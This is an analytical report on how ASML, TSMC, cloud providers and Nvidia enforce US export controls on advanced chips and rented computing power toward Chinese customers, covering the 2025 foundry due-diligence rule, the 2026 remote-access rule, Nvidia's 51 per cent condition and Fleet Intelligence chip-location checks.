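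ASML's finance chief, Roger Dassen, said in October 2026 that limits on sales would only make Chinese rivals build their own machines faster. The same month, the chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, said that Chinese lithography makers had made little progress and lacked motivation, as Caixin reported in *光刻机巨头ASML三季度营收创新高* (2026). The two statements are consistent if access to ASML's machines keeps that motivation low. Both also serve ASML's interest in continuing to sell, and neither proves that controls would fail. China has had no EUV machines since 2019, which gives it a strong motive to build one, yet ASML still has no competitor in EUV.

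### Whose instrument is it?

The record mostly supports the view that ASML is an instrument of states. Governments made the important decisions about its sales to China, and ASML followed them even when it disagreed. SpaceX, by contrast, restricted Starlink in Ukraine under rules of its own.

ASML's influence over export licences depends on persuading the officials who decide on them. Those officials have a reason to listen, because every leading-edge processor depends on ASML's machines, and any government that damaged the company would also damage chipmakers it wants to protect. This influence may have helped to keep DUV sales going for years after the EUV refusal.

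The Netherlands has formal authority over ASML. Niclas Poitiers and Tillman Schenk of Bruegel, a Brussels think tank, argue that Washington's need for Dutch cooperation gives Europe leverage. Casteels replies that they confuse Europe with the Netherlands, because each EU country controls its own exports. The Netherlands also needs American markets and components more than the United States needs Dutch consent. Europe accounted for less than 1 per cent of ASML's revenue in 2025. When the MATCH Act appeared, the Dutch government sent a delegation to lobby against it but did not threaten to withhold anything.

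Casteels is right that Washington has usually prevailed, but Dutch consent has still mattered. The Dutch government took months to adopt the 2023 rules and another year to extend them to the older models, and Chinese factories installed many DUV machines in the meantime. Members of Congress would have little reason to set allies a deadline if the Dutch simply did what Washington asked.

China can also pressure ASML. Under decrees it issued in 2026, a company from abroad can be punished severely if it drops a contract because another country's sanctions require it to. For ASML, obeying American law in China could then mean breaking Chinese law. If the MATCH Act passes and the Netherlands does not match the American limits within 150 days, a Dutch licence will no longer be enough for the machines the act covers.

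## TSMC and cloud providers: a legal duty to judge customers

A government can review each of ASML's sales because only a handful of chipmakers buy its advanced machines. TSMC manufactures for hundreds of customers, and a cloud company may open a new account within minutes. No licensing office could examine all of these orders in advance. American law therefore requires foundries and cloud providers to screen customers themselves and bear the risk of mistakes.

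### A TSMC part in a Huawei processor

In October 2024, the Canadian research firm TechInsights took apart an Ascend 910B, an AI processor from Huawei, and found a die (a piece of silicon that carries circuits) that TSMC had made. Huawei had been on the US Entity List since 2019, and TSMC said it had not supplied the company since September 2020. TSMC found that the die matched one it had made for Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer with ties to Bitmain, which makes bitcoin-mining computers. TSMC stopped shipping to Sophgo and informed the American and Taiwanese authorities. Sophgo denied doing any business with Huawei.

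Sophgo was not on the Entity List when it placed its orders, so checking its name would have found no match. It is harder to say whether TSMC had reason to know where the chips were going. TSMC had made an Ascend processor for Huawei before 2020, so it might have recognised a similar design. But a foundry's job is to manufacture a customer's design accurately, and it does not normally study what the design is for.

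In November 2024, the US Commerce Department responded with a letter ordering TSMC to stop supplying Chinese customers with AI chips made on its 7-nanometre process or finer ones. In January 2025, the department put Sophgo on the Entity List. Reuters reported in April that TSMC might face a penalty of $1 billion or more. Lennart Heim, then a researcher at the RAND think tank, estimated that TSMC had made almost three million chips that matched Sophgo's design and had probably gone to Huawei.

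### The Foundry Due Diligence Rule

In January 2025, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued a new general rule, *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), which lawyers call the Foundry Due Diligence Rule. Foundries had asked for clearer instructions. Under the October 2023 guidance, they were supposed to be suspicious of any product with more than 50 billion transistors and high-bandwidth memory, the fast stacked memory that AI processors use. BIS had since concluded that chips with fewer transistors could also exceed the legal limits. A designer could order a die with just under 50 billion transistors and then pay another company to package it into something more powerful. Some contracts also prohibited foundries from analysing the design file, which might have revealed the chip's purpose.

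Under the rule, a foundry must presume that any logic chip (one that computes rather than stores data) made on a 16/14-nanometre or finer process is a restricted data-centre processor. It must presume the same of any logic chip with non-planar transistors, which stand up from the silicon surface instead of lying flat. The presumption also applies to companies that package and test chips for others, but not to anyone further down the supply chain.

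Whether a data-centre processor is restricted depends mainly on its total processing performance (TPP), which is the number of trillions of operations it performs per second multiplied by the bit length of each operation. A chip that performs 300 trillion 16-bit operations per second has a TPP of 4,800, which is the limit. A lower limit of 1,600 applies to chips that pack their computing power into a small area. Most phone and television chips are far below both limits, but a foundry must treat even these as restricted until it has one of three kinds of evidence.

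The simplest is a statement from a designer whom the US government trusts. BIS published a list of 33 approved designers, including Nvidia, AMD, Apple, Sony and Taiwan's MediaTek. If one of them states in a datasheet that its chip is below the limits, the foundry may rely on that statement. The rule also created a class of authorised designers, whom BIS has not yet vetted. They must have their headquarters in Taiwan or in one of a group of mostly allied countries, with no ultimate parent company in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, such as China. They must also give the foundry information about themselves to pass on to BIS. Under the 2025 rule, after 13 April 2026 a designer had to apply for approval to be authorised at all, and the status expired 180 days after the designer applied.

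A foundry can also clear a chip by packaging it itself, outside China and the other embargoed countries, and certifying that the finished product has fewer than 30 billion transistors. For products without high-bandwidth memory, the limit rises to 35 billion in 2027 and 40 billion from 2029. Or one of 24 approved packaging companies can package the chip and certify the transistor count. TSMC, Samsung and Intel are on that list too.

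The foundry estimates the number of transistors by multiplying the area of the die by the number its process can fit into a square millimetre. At 90 million per square millimetre, for example, a die of 300 square millimetres counts as 27 billion transistors and passes. Two of these dies in one package count as 54 billion and fail, which is why it matters so much under the rule who does the packaging. The method usually overstates the true number, so a chip that passes is safely under the limit. In close cases, the company may estimate the number from the design file instead.

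This arrangement spares a foundry some difficult judgements. It can rely on the process it used and the size of the die, both of which it knows, instead of guessing whether a customer is honest. But transistor count is only a proxy for computing power, and some harmless chips have a great many transistors. The Bureau of Industry and Security accepted this drawback because the alternative was to rely on descriptions from people with a reason to lie.

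The foundry must also send BIS a quarterly report listing the restricted or presumed-restricted chips it sold to each authorised designer, with quantities. It must attach a know-your-customer (KYC) form of 21 questions. Some concern the company's identity, such as whether it lacks a website, whether its phone number has another country's code, and whether it shares an address with a military facility. Others concern the deal, such as whether the final destination is a freight forwarder or whether the customer is paying more than the market price. Every "yes" is a warning sign, and the foundry must record how it resolved it before going ahead.

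An honest start-up could easily raise concerns on several of these questions, for example by using a general email service, having a founder with a foreign phone number and ordering more chips than its size seems to justify. The form does not specify how good an explanation has to be. If the foundry is not satisfied, it is supposed to ask BIS for advice or apply for a licence, but it can just turn the customer down.

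BIS said it gave this work to foundries because very few companies can make such chips, so reports from them cover a much larger number of designers and packagers at the lowest cost. This is the argument for regulating through a chokepoint. Designers that want approval face a more intrusive requirement, since they must agree to on-site reviews by American officials wherever they are.

### From judging the chip to judging the owner

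The January 2025 rule still allowed a Chinese designer to use TSMC's advanced processes if its chip was small enough. According to one source in AsiaOne's *TSMC tightens China AI chip curbs* (2026), some Chinese AI chip designers were using the 7-nanometre process until 19 November 2026, two years after the letter that followed the Sophgo affair. A new rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), took effect that day. It is mostly about rented computing, but it also reduced the ways a foundry can clear a chip.

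이 (2026) explains in *美, 동남아 우회 AI칩 '패스트트랙' 닫았다…韓 파운드리·후공정 악영향 우려* that designers from certain countries can no longer rely on transistor counts, whether the foundry or an approved packager does the counting. The change affects designers located in, or with an ultimate parent based in, several groups of countries that include China and Russia. It also affects Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk of diversion. These designers now need approved or authorised status, or a licence. The aim is to stop Chinese investors from setting up a shell company in South-East Asia and splitting an AI processor into parts that each pass the transistor test.

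A Singaporean designer can apply for approval, but a Chinese-owned one cannot because the 2025 rule excludes companies whose ultimate parent is in an embargoed country. For Chinese-owned customers, TSMC has lost most of its discretion over the chip itself. It has to establish who the customer is, and the US government then decides whether to grant a licence. This moves TSMC closer to ASML's position, at least for its Chinese business.

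AsiaOne reports that TSMC immediately halted affected orders at 16 nanometres and below unless the customer obtains a licence. It told staff to check more closely where customers operate, who their parent companies and main shareholders are, who packages their chips and how the chips travel. The checks also cover orders placed through subsidiaries and intermediaries in Taiwan, the United States, Europe, Japan and South-East Asia. Samsung also suspended some shipments to Chinese customers.

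One part of the guidance seems stricter than the rule requires. Chinese designers can generally still use the older 28- and 40-nanometre processes, but only for chips without high-bandwidth memory or advanced packaging. Ordinary chips made on those processes do not fall under the presumption. A powerful enough product would still need a licence, so TSMC may be using memory and packaging as a quick test for anything that might be an AI processor. This precaution is reasonable after the Sophgo affair, but it can cost a customer an order even when no official has found anything wrong with the product.

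The effects extend beyond AI. The 16 and 14 nanometre processes are about a decade old, and Morales (2026) notes in *TSMC reportedly pauses shipments to Chinese designers* that the pause may affect chips for smartphones, televisions and cars. Small designers have the most to lose, because big ones are usually already on the approved list. According to 이, the companies that had relied on the transistor tests were mainly small and medium-sized ones without approved status.

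### Renting what one may not buy

For most of the time that the United States restricted AI chips, Chinese companies could legally rent the processors they could not buy, because BIS had advised in January 2009 that providing computing capacity over a network was not subject to export regulations. BIS confirmed this view in 2014. As the law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), BIS also held that no export took place when foreigners used software on an American server, as long as they could not download it or receive controlled technology.

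This made sense when export control was mainly about machines and secrets. A customer who rents a processor for a month does not acquire the processor or learn how to make one. But someone who wants to train an AI model needs only the results of the computation. A Chinese developer could send its data to a data centre in Malaysia, train a model on chips it could not lawfully import, and download the finished model.

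In *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (2023), Janet Egan and Lennart Heim proposed that the US government require cloud companies to identify their largest AI customers, much as banks must identify account holders. They argued that controls on rented computing can be more precise than controls on chips, because a provider can limit a customer's computing power as well as cut it off entirely. The scheme would have applied only above a computing threshold, which the government would adjust as technology changed, so that providers could leave ordinary customers alone.

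Heim and several co-authors developed the idea in *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024), which proposes four roles for cloud providers. As securers, they would protect AI systems and data centres from theft and attack. As record keepers, they would collect information about large customers and make it available to the government. As verifiers, they would check whether customers' activities match what they declared. As enforcers, they would restrict or cut off customers who break the rules.

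The verifying role raises a privacy problem, since businesses keep some of their most valuable secrets on rented computers. Heim and his co-authors answer that providers can learn a good deal without reading those secrets. A provider must already know how many processors a customer used, and for how long, to send a bill. Combined with other technical data, such as traffic between the processors, this may be enough to distinguish a large training run from the everyday use of a finished model. Their argument is persuasive about measuring how much computing a customer uses but weaker about identifying its purpose, because training a model to design drugs and training one to design weapons can look much the same from outside.

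The US government took up part of the plan in January 2024, when BIS proposed that American cloud companies and their foreign resellers verify the identity of every foreign customer, including names, addresses, means of payment and IP addresses. They would also have had to report any foreign customer training a large AI model that could help in cyberattacks. The reporting duty rested on an executive order that President Joe Biden signed in October 2023 and Donald Trump revoked on his first day back in office in January 2025. The proposal mostly required providers to keep records and report, and they would not have needed permission to serve an ordinary Chinese company.

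KYC returned in a narrower form in January 2026, as a condition for export licences. Until then, BIS had by default refused licences to sell advanced AI processors to China. It now reviews applications case by case for chips with a total processing performance below 21,000 and a total memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second, such as Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026). Among other conditions, applicants must have KYC procedures that guard against unauthorised remote access (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026). BIS thus recognised that a licensed buyer could rent its chips to someone who would not have received a licence.

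### The rule on remote access

The rule of November 2026 applies the idea to data centres in general. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued it, but the agency's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) states that the Treasury and the National Security Council, which advises the president, directed and wrote the rule. "Super intelligence" in the title means ordinary AI, because an executive order had changed the official term.

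The new section 744.24 of the export regulations treats a certain kind of processor rental as a forbidden use of the processor, rather than declaring the rental itself an export. A company needs a licence to export a covered chip, re-export it from one foreign country to another, or transfer it within a foreign country if it knows the chip will go into a data centre that provides significant computing power to certain customers. These customers are companies whose headquarters, or whose ultimate parent's headquarters, are in Macau or an arms-embargoed country. China is one such country, and for this purpose it includes Hong Kong. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* concludes that the rule greatly narrows the 2009 opinion without overturning it entirely.

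As a side effect of this legal design, chips that never leave the United States seem to fall outside the section, even if a Chinese company rents them from abroad. The rule's summary accordingly refers to overseas data centres.

According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), computing power is "significant" when it totals more than 12,000,000 TPP. Providers must add up the processors in linked data centres, which are sites connected so that they share resources, balance workloads and copy data as a single system. A company therefore cannot stay below the threshold by splitting a cluster between two linked buildings.

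The section covers AI processors, computers that contain them, and related software and technology. It lacks the exemption, found in many US export rules, for foreign-made products in which controlled American content is only a minor share of the value. A server that contains a single covered chip therefore falls under the rule.

Under the knowledge standard, a chip seller has to ask the data centre about its tenants before the sale. The duty then passes to the data centre. If the operator later starts providing significant computing power to a Chinese-owned customer, that change of use requires a licence, even if the operator took no part in the original sale.

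Suppose that a data-centre company in Japan buys 2,000 H200s for Japanese customers, and the seller has no reason to expect any others. A year later, a Chinese-owned games company rents 500 of them, which comes to about 7.9 million TPP and needs no licence. If the games company then asks for 300 more, the total would rise to about 12.7 million TPP, and the Japanese company would need a licence before agreeing, even though no chips would move.

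BIS reviews licence applications case by case. Data centres that were providing significant computing power to such customers before the rule appeared have 90 days from 19 November, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence. Those that continue without one may "face future export restrictions", which could mean no more American chips. Under a separate clause, some shipments already on their way have 30 days to arrive. The public may comment on the rule until 19 January 2027, but it applies in the meantime.

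The main exception is for commercial recommender systems, which choose the products or videos a customer sees. The Bureau of Industry and Security reasons that they threaten national security less. The exception probably matters a great deal to Chinese online shops and social media companies with users abroad, because ranking content for hundreds of millions of people takes a lot of computing power.

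The rule also requires a licence to send advanced AI chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, regardless of who the data centre's customers are. Companies with an American headquarters or ultimate parent are exempt if the seller reports the transactions. An American cloud company can therefore equip a data centre in Malaysia without a licence, while a Malaysian competitor needs one.

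### How many processors reach the threshold

According to Nvidia's published specifications, an H200 processor can perform about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second. Multiplying by eight gives a TPP of 15,832, so it takes 758 H200s to cross the 12,000,000 TPP threshold. Companies usually install H200s in servers of eight, which makes 95 servers.

The newer processors in Nvidia's Blackwell generation are much faster, and Nvidia sells them in racks of 72.

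| Processor | Operations per second | TPP | Number that exceeds the threshold | Equipment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H200 | 1,979 trillion (8-bit) | 15,832 | 758 | 95 servers of 8 |
| Blackwell, in a GB200 rack | about 5,000 trillion (8-bit) | about 40,000 | 301 | 5 racks of 72 |
| Blackwell Ultra, in a GB300 rack | about 15,000 trillion (4-bit) | about 60,000 | 201 | 3 racks of 72 |

Nvidia's brochures often give a figure twice as high as the one used in this calculation. The higher figure assumes that the processor can skip some multiplications because many of the numbers are zero, but the regulations count only calculations without this shortcut. A provider that used the higher figure for the H200 would think it had reached the limit at 379 processors and might turn away a customer it could lawfully serve.

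The threshold is low by industry standards, since a large AI data centre has many thousands of processors. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported training its V3 model, released in December 2024, on 2,048 H800s, a version of Nvidia's chip for the Chinese market. Their combined TPP was about 32 million, or 2.7 times the threshold. A customer just under the threshold could perform about 750,000 trillion 16-bit operations per second. If it used 40 per cent of that capacity, it would need more than ten years to reach 10<sup>26</sup> operations, the amount above which Biden's order required developers to report a training run.

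But TPP measures only speed, so the threshold ignores how long a customer uses the processors. A company that rents 700 H200s for three years stays under it, despite doing far more computing than one that exceeds it by renting 800 for a weekend. The Bureau of Industry and Security wants to restrict both the training and the running of advanced models, and a modest cluster running all year can process many queries. A limit on speed is easier to check than one on total use, since the provider only has to know how many processors it has made available.

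### What the provider has to decide

A provider has to settle several questions before it can tell which side of the 12,000,000 threshold a customer is on, starting with who owns the customer. The legal test depends on where the customer and its ultimate parent have their headquarters, but the due diligence that BIS demands covers any direct or indirect ownership or control by people in the countries concerned. A Singaporean start-up with Chinese founders and a large Chinese investor but no Chinese parent can therefore pass the headquarters test and still look risky, especially if it moved to Singapore recently.

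The provider must then decide which customers' computing power to add together. The rule covers direct and indirect access, so a customer that buys through a reseller counts. BIS's summary refers to computing power for "an entity", but Morrison Foerster refers to companies in the plural, so a cautious provider with two unrelated Chinese tenants, each at seven million TPP, would probably add them together. Morrison Foerster advises operators with several sites to check whether the sites count as linked, and to consider keeping the computing power that serves Chinese customers separate from the rest. A company's network design can therefore affect whether it needs a licence.

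Splitting an order among several providers is harder to detect. A customer could rent 700 H200s from each of three companies, and none of them would see the other two accounts. If one provider learned of the arrangement, it would have to consider whether the three rentals formed a single system. Otherwise, each could honestly report that its customer was below the threshold.

To apply the exception for recommender systems, a provider must judge what a customer is using its processors for. The same processors can rank videos or train a chatbot. Billing records show how busy they are, and the methods in *Governing Through the Cloud* might show whether they are training a model or running one. Neither would show whether the model is a recommender system, because those need training too. The provider could rely on a written promise, ask for technical evidence or inspect the customer's work, though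 most customers would resist an inspection. A promise is easy to get, but it may not protect a provider that has ignored signs that the customer is doing something else.

The provider must keep checking customers after accepting them, because a company may change hands, expand its account or start a new project, and any of these may create a need for a licence. The provider must decide how often to check and what information counts as reason to know. Banks face the same problem with money laundering, but they have had decades of guidance and court cases. This rule was barely two weeks old at the beginning of December 2026.

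Morrison Foerster notes that the rule contains "significant but contestable assertions" about whether earlier arrangements with Chinese customers were legal. A provider that relied on the 2009 opinion may therefore be unsure whether applying for a licence would also bring its past business under scrutiny.

Finally, the provider decides whether to apply for a licence for a doubtful customer, reduce the account to below the threshold or close it. Applying takes time and the answer is uncertain, so for a small account the provider may find it easier to refuse, even if BIS would have approved the customer. Companies can also be stricter than the law requires. Nvidia attaches tougher conditions to its own sales, and cloud providers have cut off some customers for political reasons unrelated to how many processors they rent.

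## Nvidia: rules a supplier writes for its own customers

In early November 2026, the American rule on remote access had not yet taken effect, but Nvidia was reportedly already restricting rentals to Chinese companies. It had told cloud providers that new contracts would require them to make most of their sales to non-Chinese customers, a condition no law imposed.

### The 51 per cent rule

The *Financial Times* reported the condition on 3 November, citing five people familiar with the matter. Stan's *Nvidia tells cloud partners to cap Chinese business at 49%, FT reports* (2026) says that cloud providers must sell at least 51 per cent of their services to non-Chinese companies. Existing contracts are exempt. Nvidia had never imposed such a limit before, and its sales force and regional teams told customers about it in conversation, putting nothing in writing. ServerNews' *NVIDIA ограничила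 сотрудничество облачных провайдеров с Китаем* (2026) adds that the rule applies to customers worldwide.

Nvidia was now limiting a chip rental business that one of its own earlier measures had helped to create. To keep its chips from being resold to China, Nvidia had drawn up a list of customers who had passed its checks. ServerNews reports that the list cut the number of Nvidia's Asian customers by more than half and reduced smuggling, which pushed Chinese technology companies towards renting. ByteDance, which owns TikTok, arranged to use 36,000 chips through Aolani Cloud, a South-East Asian provider, and the Chinese internet company Tencent agreed to rent 100,000 from the American company Oracle.

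Nobody has published the 51 per cent rule, so its meaning is uncertain. Stan describes a share of services, whereas Udinmwen (2026), in *Nvidia targets China's AI workarounds by imposing strict limits*, describes a share of revenue. The two can differ considerably. If a provider rented older processors cheaply to Chinese customers and newer ones at high prices to everyone else, Chinese companies could use most of its machines but bring in less than half of its revenue. It is also unclear whether a Singaporean company with a Chinese parent counts as Chinese. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tells data center operators to limit business from Chinese customers* points out that providers must now track the Chinese share of their business, but they don't know exactly how Nvidia would calculate it.

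The reports mention no auditors for the rule, so the sales teams presumably enforce it as well as communicate it. They know the customers and negotiate the contracts, so they are well placed to ask questions. But their job is also to sell chips, and an unwritten rule is easy to apply more strictly to some customers than to others.

One company in Singapore told the *Financial Times* that the rule would "definitely hurt business" if Nvidia enforced it strictly, because customers without ties to China are hard to find there. When the news agency AFP asked about the rule, Nvidia neither confirmed nor denied it, but replied that American AI infrastructure has to win worldwide and that US policy encourages cloud providers to build on American technology. That reply explains why Nvidia wants foreign cloud companies to buy its chips, but not why it would limit whom they serve. A Chinese foreign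 ministry spokeswoman, Mao Ning, had not heard of the report but called for a "fair, transparent and non-discriminatory business environment".

### Two limits on the same business

The US government's rule, with its threshold of 12 million TPP for Chinese-owned customers, took effect sixteen days after the report. Nvidia's rule limits the Chinese share of a provider's business, while the government's limits the amount of computing power, so a provider can comply with one and break the other.

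Imagine two providers, each with a single data centre. The larger has 100 million TPP, or about 6,300 Nvidia H200 processors, and Chinese companies use 30 per cent of that capacity. The smaller has 15 million TPP, or about 950 H200s, and Chinese companies use 60 per cent. Suppose each customer's share of computing power matches its share of sales, and leave aside other licence requirements, such as the one for chips sent to Malaysia or Singapore.

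| | Larger provider | Smaller provider |
|---|---|---|
| Total computing power | 100 million TPP | 15 million TPP |
| Chinese share | 30 per cent | 60 per cent |
| Computing power in Chinese use | 30 million TPP | 9 million TPP |
| Nvidia's rule (at most 49 per cent Chinese) | Meets it | Breaks it |
| Legal threshold (12 million TPP) | Over it, needs a licence | Under it, needs no licence |

Which limit is tighter depends on the provider's size. Nvidia's rule allows Chinese customers 49 per cent of a provider's total capacity, which equals the legal limit of 12 million TPP when the total is about 24.5 million TPP, or about 1,550 H200s. Nvidia's rule is stricter for providers below that size, and the law is stricter for those above it. The larger provider could give Chinese companies only 12 per cent of its capacity without a licence, although Nvidia would allow them almost half.

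The smaller provider could get around its problem by growing. If it added about 3.4 million TPP and rented it all to non-Chinese customers, the Chinese share would fall to 49 per cent without Chinese companies losing any processors. It would probably buy the extra chips from Nvidia.

A limit on shares is poorly suited to slowing Chinese AI development, because it does not cap how much computing a Chinese company can rent and it restricts small providers most. It makes more sense as a way to avoid providers that exist mainly to serve Chinese clients, since these have the strongest reason to hide who their customers are. Nvidia has not said which purpose it had in mind, or whether the rule still applies now that the legal threshold is in force.

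A provider over the legal threshold can apply for a licence, but nobody has described a similar procedure for Nvidia's rule. Nvidia also tells its customers about the government's rule. Two days before that rule took effect, Morales (2026) reported in *Nvidia warns customers of new US rule* that Nvidia had warned customers that serving Chinese clients could expose them to lawsuits.

### Fleet Intelligence

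A rule about who may use a chip is of little use if the chip has been secretly moved elsewhere. Nvidia's main tool for checking this is Fleet Intelligence, a monitoring service for the companies that run its processors. According to TechSpot, the operator installs a small program on its servers that sends data to a dashboard on Nvidia's cloud platform, where the operator can view all its sites at once or a single machine. The data cover energy use, hardware health and location, and PC Guide adds usage, configuration and errors. Much of this has nothing to do with export control but helps operators find failing parts or idle machines.

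The service also checks whether a processor is genuine through a method called attestation. The processor produces a signed statement about itself, and a remote NVIDIA service compares it with reference records. A forger would need the secret key inside the chip to produce a valid signature.

Nvidia's servers estimate a chip's location by sending it a message and timing the reply. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so if the round trip takes two milliseconds, the chip cannot be more than 200 kilometres away. Shanghai is about 3,800 kilometres from Singapore, so a round trip between them would take at least 38 milliseconds. Slow equipment or an indirect route can make a chip seem further away than it is, but nothing can make the signal travel faster. The method is therefore better at proving that a chip is near a given server than at finding one that has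 disappeared.

Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) cites an estimate by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology that timing of this kind is accurate to about 20 miles at best. This is enough to distinguish Singapore from Shanghai, but not two nearby data centres. An adversary might also fake the location, for example by having a machine near the server answer for the chip. Attestation makes this harder, but according to Voltgrid News, Nvidia supports it only on its Blackwell and Vera Rubin processors. Converge Digest (2026) reports that the service also runs on the older Hopper generation, which includes the H200. If both reports are right, Hopper chips would be easier to impersonate.

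Even a perfect location check would not show who is renting the processor. It would give the same result for a Chinese developer and a Malaysian bank using the same chips in Malaysia. Fleet Intelligence therefore helps to enforce limits on where chips go, but does little to enforce the 51 per cent rule or the legal threshold on remote access.

### From an option to a condition of supply

Nvidia introduced the service in 2025 as an option for customers, and Tom's Hardware immediately noted that smugglers would not sign up. In May 2026, Nvidia made it generally available for free. It then reportedly required cloud providers in South-East Asia to join a monitoring programme if they wanted official partner status (Tom's Hardware, *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*).

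On 30 November, NVIDIA announced that it would require all neoclouds based outside the United States to use Fleet Intelligence. When the program was optional, a processor that sent no reports probably belonged to a customer who had not installed it. Once a provider has to connect every processor, missing reports are a warning sign, though they do not show where the processor went.

Voltgrid News notes that Nvidia's announcement did not give a starting date, list the chips covered or explain what would happen to a provider that refused. The service covered more than 100,000 processors at the time, about as many as Tencent alone agreed to rent from Oracle. The requirement would not apply to those chips because Oracle is an American company.

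Nvidia says Fleet Intelligence lets customers verify the identity and location of their chips for audits by BIS, so a private company's monitoring system would supply evidence to a public regulator. ASML's remote data on its lithography machines have a similar use, but ASML collects them itself. With Fleet Intelligence, the company under suspicion installs and runs the reporting program, which is why the value of the evidence depends heavily on attestation. Nvidia has not said whether BIS will receive the data outside audits.

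Customers may readily accept the tool despite its tracking. Martin (2026), in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*, spoke to Richard Rudometkin, a sales executive at International Computer Concepts, an American Nvidia partner with a hub in Malaysia. Rudometkin said his company would gladly promise to use the tool if this helped its customers get chips approved. He was more worried about the new export rules, which he said had put honest Malaysian customers through another layer of checks after they had already passed screening, and risked "vilifying an entire region".

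Nvidia also said it would keep visiting customers' sites after delivery to confirm that its products were still where they were allowed to be. An inspector can open a cabinet and compare serial numbers with the sales records, which no timing measurement can do. But a visit only shows where the chips are that day, and the owner may have had time to prepare, so the visits and the software are useful checks on each other.

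### Why Nvidia cannot switch a chip off

Nvidia could enforce its rules much more forcefully if it could disable chips remotely. A smuggled processor would then be worth little, and a provider that broke the 51 per cent rule could lose the use of machines it already had. Nvidia has refused to build a kill switch. After Chinese authorities accused it of hiding backdoors in its products, it denied that its chips contained any backdoors, kill switches or spyware, according to Briefly's *Nvidia developing new service to track GPU health, location*.

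In August 2025, Nvidia's chief security officer, David Reber, argued in a company blog post that hackers who learned to operate a kill switch could shut down computers that hospitals and other essential services depend on. He rejected the comparison with features that let people locate or erase their phones remotely, saying those are optional software features that the user controls.

The security argument is serious, since a single flaw in such a switch could affect every processor that contained it. Nvidia also has a commercial reason to make it. Foreign buyers would be reluctant to build on chips that an American company, or the American government through it, could turn off, and Ukraine's experience with Starlink would do little to reassure them. Reber's distinction has since become less clear, because Fleet Intelligence, though still software that only reports, will no longer be optional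 for foreign neoclouds.

Without a way to switch off processors it has already sold, Nvidia's main penalty is to refuse the next order. This is a powerful threat against a cloud company that plans to stay in business, because its customers will want each new generation of processors, but it means very little to a company set up to buy one large shipment and disappear.

### Nvidia as rule-maker, judge and inspector

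Taken together, Nvidia's measures cover nearly all of a regulator's work.

| Measure | Regulatory function | Source of the rule |
|---|---|---|
| 51 per cent rule | Making rules | Nvidia |
| List of approved customers | Deciding who qualifies | Nvidia's checks, partly to comply with export law |
| Compulsory Fleet Intelligence | Making rules and monitoring | Nvidia, to help enforce export law |
| Visits after delivery | Monitoring | Nvidia, to help enforce export law |
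| Refusing further chips or partner status | Punishing | Nvidia, with no published penalties |

Punishment is the least developed part of Nvidia's rules. The company has described its monitoring in some detail but has said almost nothing about what it does when it finds a violation.

Nvidia is also setting up an organisation to do this work. On 17 November, its board created a committee to oversee national security and export control. Under the programme announced on 30 November, a new chief compliance officer will report to both the chief executive, Jensen Huang, and the board, and the chief security officer will report to Huang. A new vice president will lead a team of people with government experience who will assess the security risk of products, services and customers. This team may take some decisions about customers away from sales staff. Nvidia was still looking for a chief compliance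 officer when it announced the programme, and Huang remains in charge of both sales and security.

### How voluntary were the rules?

No law required the 51 per cent rule, and it cost Nvidia potential business, but Nvidia had good reason to expect a law. The House of Representatives had passed a bill against Chinese remote access in January 2026. The Commerce Department was under criticism and had been working on a rule that, according to The Information's *Commerce Department Finalizing Long-Awaited AI Remote Access Rule*, those waiting for it considered long overdue. Nvidia may have hoped that a mild limit of its own would make a strict one seem unnecessary. If so, it failed, because the government's threshold is far tighter for any large provider.

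Nvidia may also have acted out of legal caution. In the November rule, BIS questioned the legality of some earlier rentals to Chinese companies. If Nvidia knew this was coming, it might have wanted to reduce its exposure first.

Nvidia had a usable tool in Fleet Intelligence for about a year, but made it compulsory for foreign neoclouds only under pressure from Congress, which was close to demanding something similar. Congress was considering the Chip Security Act, which would require location verification on advanced chips, and Nvidia made its announcement in the week that Huang was due to testify there about Chinese access to its products. *Nvidia export compliance push aims to 'protect American technology'* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites Bloomberg's view that the programme was a shift from Nvidia's past opposition to tighter controls.

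Nvidia also promised to apply the Commerce Department's remote access rule "worldwide", but the rule already covers exports to every country, so for the most part Nvidia was promising to obey the law. It would go further only if it applied the threshold to data centres inside the United States, which the rule seems to leave out, and Nvidia did not say in the announcement that it would.

Despite this pressure, the measures are still Nvidia's rules and not the government's. Officials may have made Nvidia feel it had to act, but there is no public evidence that they chose the 51 per cent limit, exempted existing contracts or told Nvidia to keep the rule unwritten. Those choices determine which providers get chips, and as far as outsiders can tell, Nvidia made them.

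Nvidia now asks for less of this discretion. It says Congress and the administration should decide which chips may go to countries of concern and in what quantities, and it supports a law that would give the remote access rule a firmer legal basis. Nvidia also has a commercial reason to support a law. Its own rule binds only its own customers, so a provider that dislikes the rule can turn to AMD, but a law would bind AMD's customers too.

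## DNA synthesis companies: screening by an industry code

Nvidia can set rules alone because many of its customers would struggle to replace its chips. A DNA synthesis company has much less power, since a customer it refuses can order the same sequence from a competitor that day. In 2009, a group of competitors tried to solve this by agreeing on a common rule, before the US government had published one.

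### Why competitors wrote a security rule

In 2002, scientists at the State University of New York at Stony Brook made infectious poliovirus from short pieces of commercially available DNA, without starting from live virus. Epstein, Williams and Sharkey (2026) point out in *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies* that the result was not surprising, since researchers had already produced poliovirus from cloned DNA in the early 1980s. But the earlier work started from the virus's own genetic material. Eckard Wimmer, one of the Stony Brook scientists, said the study was meant to warn that terrorists could make biological weapons "without needing the real thing".

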